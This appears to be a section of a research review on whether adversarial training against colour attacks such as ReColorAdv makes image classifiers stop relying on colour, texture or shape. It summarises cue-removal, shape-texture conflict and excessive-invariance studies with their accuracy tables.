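If an attack can turn any hue into any other, a classifier that is robust to it can't be using absolute hue, so it has stopped using part of the colour cue. It could still use the difference in hue between two parts of an image, such as a bird's head and body, because shifting every hue by the same angle preserves that difference.

A bounded attack such as ReColorAdv leaves more room. A network could tolerate a slightly greener lemon and still use yellow to tell lemons from limes. Four kinds of test could show whether it does:

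- Remove the cue from the test pictures and measure how far accuracy falls. A model that ignores colour should do equally well in greyscale.
- Compare classes that depend on colour with classes that don't. If training has removed the colour cue, clean accuracy should fall most for classes such as lemons and limes.
- Combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and record which of the two classes the model chooses.
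- Change the cue where the correct answer depends on it. If someone recolours a red traffic light green, a model that reports the signal should change its answer.

Testing a network with a cue removed can overstate or understate how much it relies on that cue. A network that has never trained on greyscale pictures may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, even if it makes little use of colour. Hosseini and Poovendran trained their network with random saturation shifts between −1 and 1, which turned a pixel with a saturation of 0.3 completely grey in 35% of the shifted copies. That network might do well in greyscale and still use colour whenever it is present.

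### Greyscale networks under ReColorAdv

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained two networks that convert every picture to greyscale before classifying it.

| Input and training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv in RGB | L∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Greyscale, ordinary | 88.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Colour, ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 43.5% | 5.7% |
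| Greyscale, ReColorAdv | 85.8% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 4.2% |

The colour network trained on ReColorAdv still seems to use colour, because its clean accuracy was 88.7%, while a greyscale network trained on the same attack reached only 85.8%. An ordinary greyscale network reached 88.3%, but that comparison is less fair because adversarial training can lower accuracy for reasons other than making a network ignore colour.

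Colour therefore added 3.9 points of accuracy after ordinary training and 2.9 points after ReColorAdv training. The ReColorAdv-trained network still appears to use colour, though perhaps a little less than the ordinarily trained one. The 2.9-point gap equals 290 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test pictures, but a second training run might give a different gap.

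This evidence is indirect because the greyscale results come from separately trained networks, and Laidlaw and Feizi did not test the colour network with colour removed. The advantage of colour may also have little to do with learning which colours objects usually have, such as green for frogs. Greyscale conversion can give two different colours the same grey and so erase the edge between them. A smooth recolouring mostly preserves such edges, so a network could use them and still withstand ReColorAdv.

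Discarding colour does not protect a network. The ordinary greyscale network's accuracy fell to 4.1% under ReColorAdv, even though the attack could affect it only by changing lightness, by at most 6 units out of 100. The attack changes the colour picture before it is converted to greyscale, so it can lighten reds and darken greens that would otherwise have become the same grey. Colour therefore still helps the attacker choose which pixels to change. After ReColorAdv training, the greyscale network did worse than the colour network in every column.

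### Pictures whose shape and texture disagree

The best-known test of texture reliance comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

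$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape share of 95.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 22.1%, so it usually called the cat an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. To check that this removed texture as a useful cue, they trained networks that can combine evidence only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network's top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of stylised ones.

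A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures had a shape share of 81%, but its clean accuracy on photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on photographs. Some of this loss arises because photographs differ from stylised pictures. Training on both gave a clean accuracy of 74.6%, and further training on photographs alone raised it to 76.7%.

The 81% figure is for the network trained only on stylised pictures. A network trained on both kinds could use texture in photographs and shape elsewhere, so its high clean accuracy doesn't prove that it can do without texture. Shape-ResNet, which did very badly against shifts of hue and saturation, is the version with further training on photographs.

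Colour training may also change how much a network relies on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training with colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced networks' preference for texture, while training on random crops increased it. Tests of a colour-trained network should therefore measure its reliance on both colour and texture.

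### Pixel noise and the shift towards shape

Adversarial training can change which cues a network uses even when the attack targets no particular cue. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared three ordinary ImageNet networks with versions adversarially trained on L2 noise. The average shape share was about 25% for the ordinary networks and 67% for the adversarially trained versions.

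They also removed shape by cutting pictures into squares and shuffling the squares. Separately, they removed texture by using stylised pictures, black-and-white pictures with no greys, and silhouettes. Apart from the conflict test, the table includes only pictures that both versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly when unaltered, so both start from 100% accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | L2-trained ResNet-50 |
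|---|---|---|
| Shape share on conflicting pictures | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on shuffled squares | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on stylised pictures | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy in black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The L2-trained network did worse without shape and better without texture, as expected from the conflict test. The other two architectures followed the same pattern, except that L2 training slightly lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on stylised pictures. These results support Dunn and colleagues' explanation of their finding that Lp training makes networks more vulnerable to coarse generator edits.

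The shift towards shape came with a drop in clean accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50. This doesn't prove that using texture less caused the drop, because L2 training also changes many other things in a network.

The evidence on colour is mixed. The first-layer edge detectors in the L2-trained AlexNet were often black and white, while those in the ordinary network were colourful. But individual neurons in the L2-trained networks tended to respond to simpler patterns, including colours and textures, rather than whole objects. Neither observation shows how much the networks' final answers depend on colour, and Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen did not test the networks in greyscale.

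### Measuring reliance by removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that pictures with conflicting shape and texture are a poor measure of how much a model relies on either. A model may prefer texture when the two disagree because the texture is more prominent, even if it would do well without it. Geirhos and colleagues' pictures also spread the borrowed texture over the background, and the texture often included colour and small pieces of shape. The people in that study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

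Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured what share of its original accuracy each model kept. They removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. They disrupted shape by dividing pictures into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people did the same task, viewing each picture for a fifth of a second.

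| Share of original accuracy kept | No colour | Less texture | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 98.4% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on small pieces of shape than on texture. The two studies need not contradict each other, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise most objects when texture is fainter.

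The test probably understates reliance on texture. The team's measurements show that the smoothing filter left about half the texture in place. The team also chose mainly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may remain easy to classify after losing a cue. In a separate analysis of all thousand ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% with texture reduced and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle.

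Colour mattered less than texture in 77.6% of those classes. The classes that depended unusually strongly on colour included sunglasses and coffeepots, which come in many colours. A tester comparing colour-dependent classes with others should therefore measure which classes depend on colour instead of guessing from the objects.

Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once from everyday photographs and found that networks lost almost all their accuracy when only colour remained. Colour adds little to such pictures when shape is available, so a network could stop using it and lose only a few points of clean accuracy. But converting pictures to greyscale sharply lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets, where colour often helps with diagnosis. A defence that removes the colour cue with little loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore greatly reduce accuracy on medical pictures.

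### Changes that should alter the answer

A robust model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal O(x)$ the label that people give to picture $x$. If the classifier is right about $x$, an invariance adversarial example is a picture $x^*$ with

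$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal O(x^*)\ne\mathcal O(x).$$

People must still be able to give $x^*$ a label, so turning the picture into a grey smudge does not count.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an L∞ limit), people agreed on a new label for 37% of 100 altered pictures. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, people agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

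Robust models often missed alterations that changed people's answers. On such alterations with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The sample was small, because only about a fifth of the automatic alterations at that limit changed people's answers. The undefended network also missed most of the changes, so adversarial training worsened an existing fault.

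One defence was proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits under any noise of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only about 60% of them. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct label.

Ordinary test sets don't reveal the problem, since both the undefended and the robust networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how this can happen. The true label is the sign of a number $x_1$, which is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. A second number, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and nearly always has the same sign as $x_1$ in the training data.

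A classifier that uses only $x_2$ withstands noise of up to 0.99, because such noise cannot change the sign of $x_2$. But noise of just over 0.5 can change the sign of $x_1$, and with it the true label, so this classifier is robust for the wrong reason. If the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 99% of the data, it scores 99% both on clean data and under noise of 0.99. A classifier that correctly used $x_1$ would appear to fail at that noise level.

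The same could happen with colour when a hue shift makes a lemon look like a lime but the image keeps its old label in training. The damage would hardly show on CIFAR-10, because its classes, such as frog and ship, differ in more than colour. GAT's unlimited hue shifts are riskier on ImageNet.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced excessive invariance by also rotating and shifting the training digits, but their networks trained with strong noise still did worse than an undefended network. For colour training, setting separate hue limits for each class, or leaving out recoloured pictures whose labels people no longer accept, would be a more direct precaution.

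### Missing tests on semantically trained networks

None of the studies of colour, texture or generator training described above seems to have directly measured how much the trained network relies on colour or texture. Burgert and colleagues did not describe any of their models as adversarially trained, and Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen used only L2 noise. Besides the greyscale networks, the closest evidence comes from Shu and colleagues, who tested their style-trained network on sketches. Sketches lack most of a photograph's colour and texture, so the network's gain of about four points may reflect a small shift towards shape. However, sketches also differ from photographs in other ways.

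A better test would need no new training. Someone could convert the CIFAR-10 test pictures to greyscale and run them through the ordinary and ReColorAdv-trained colour networks. Because the two have different clean accuracies, the tester could use the scale that Burgert and colleagues apply when comparing datasets:

$$\text{accuracy kept}=\frac{A_{\text{grey}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{colour}}-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

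On CIFAR-10, $A_{\text{chance}}$ is 10%. If the ReColorAdv-trained network keeps nearly all its accuracy and the ordinary one does not, training has probably made the network rely much less on colour. If both lose a similar share, the trained network has more likely learned to tolerate small colour changes while still using colour.
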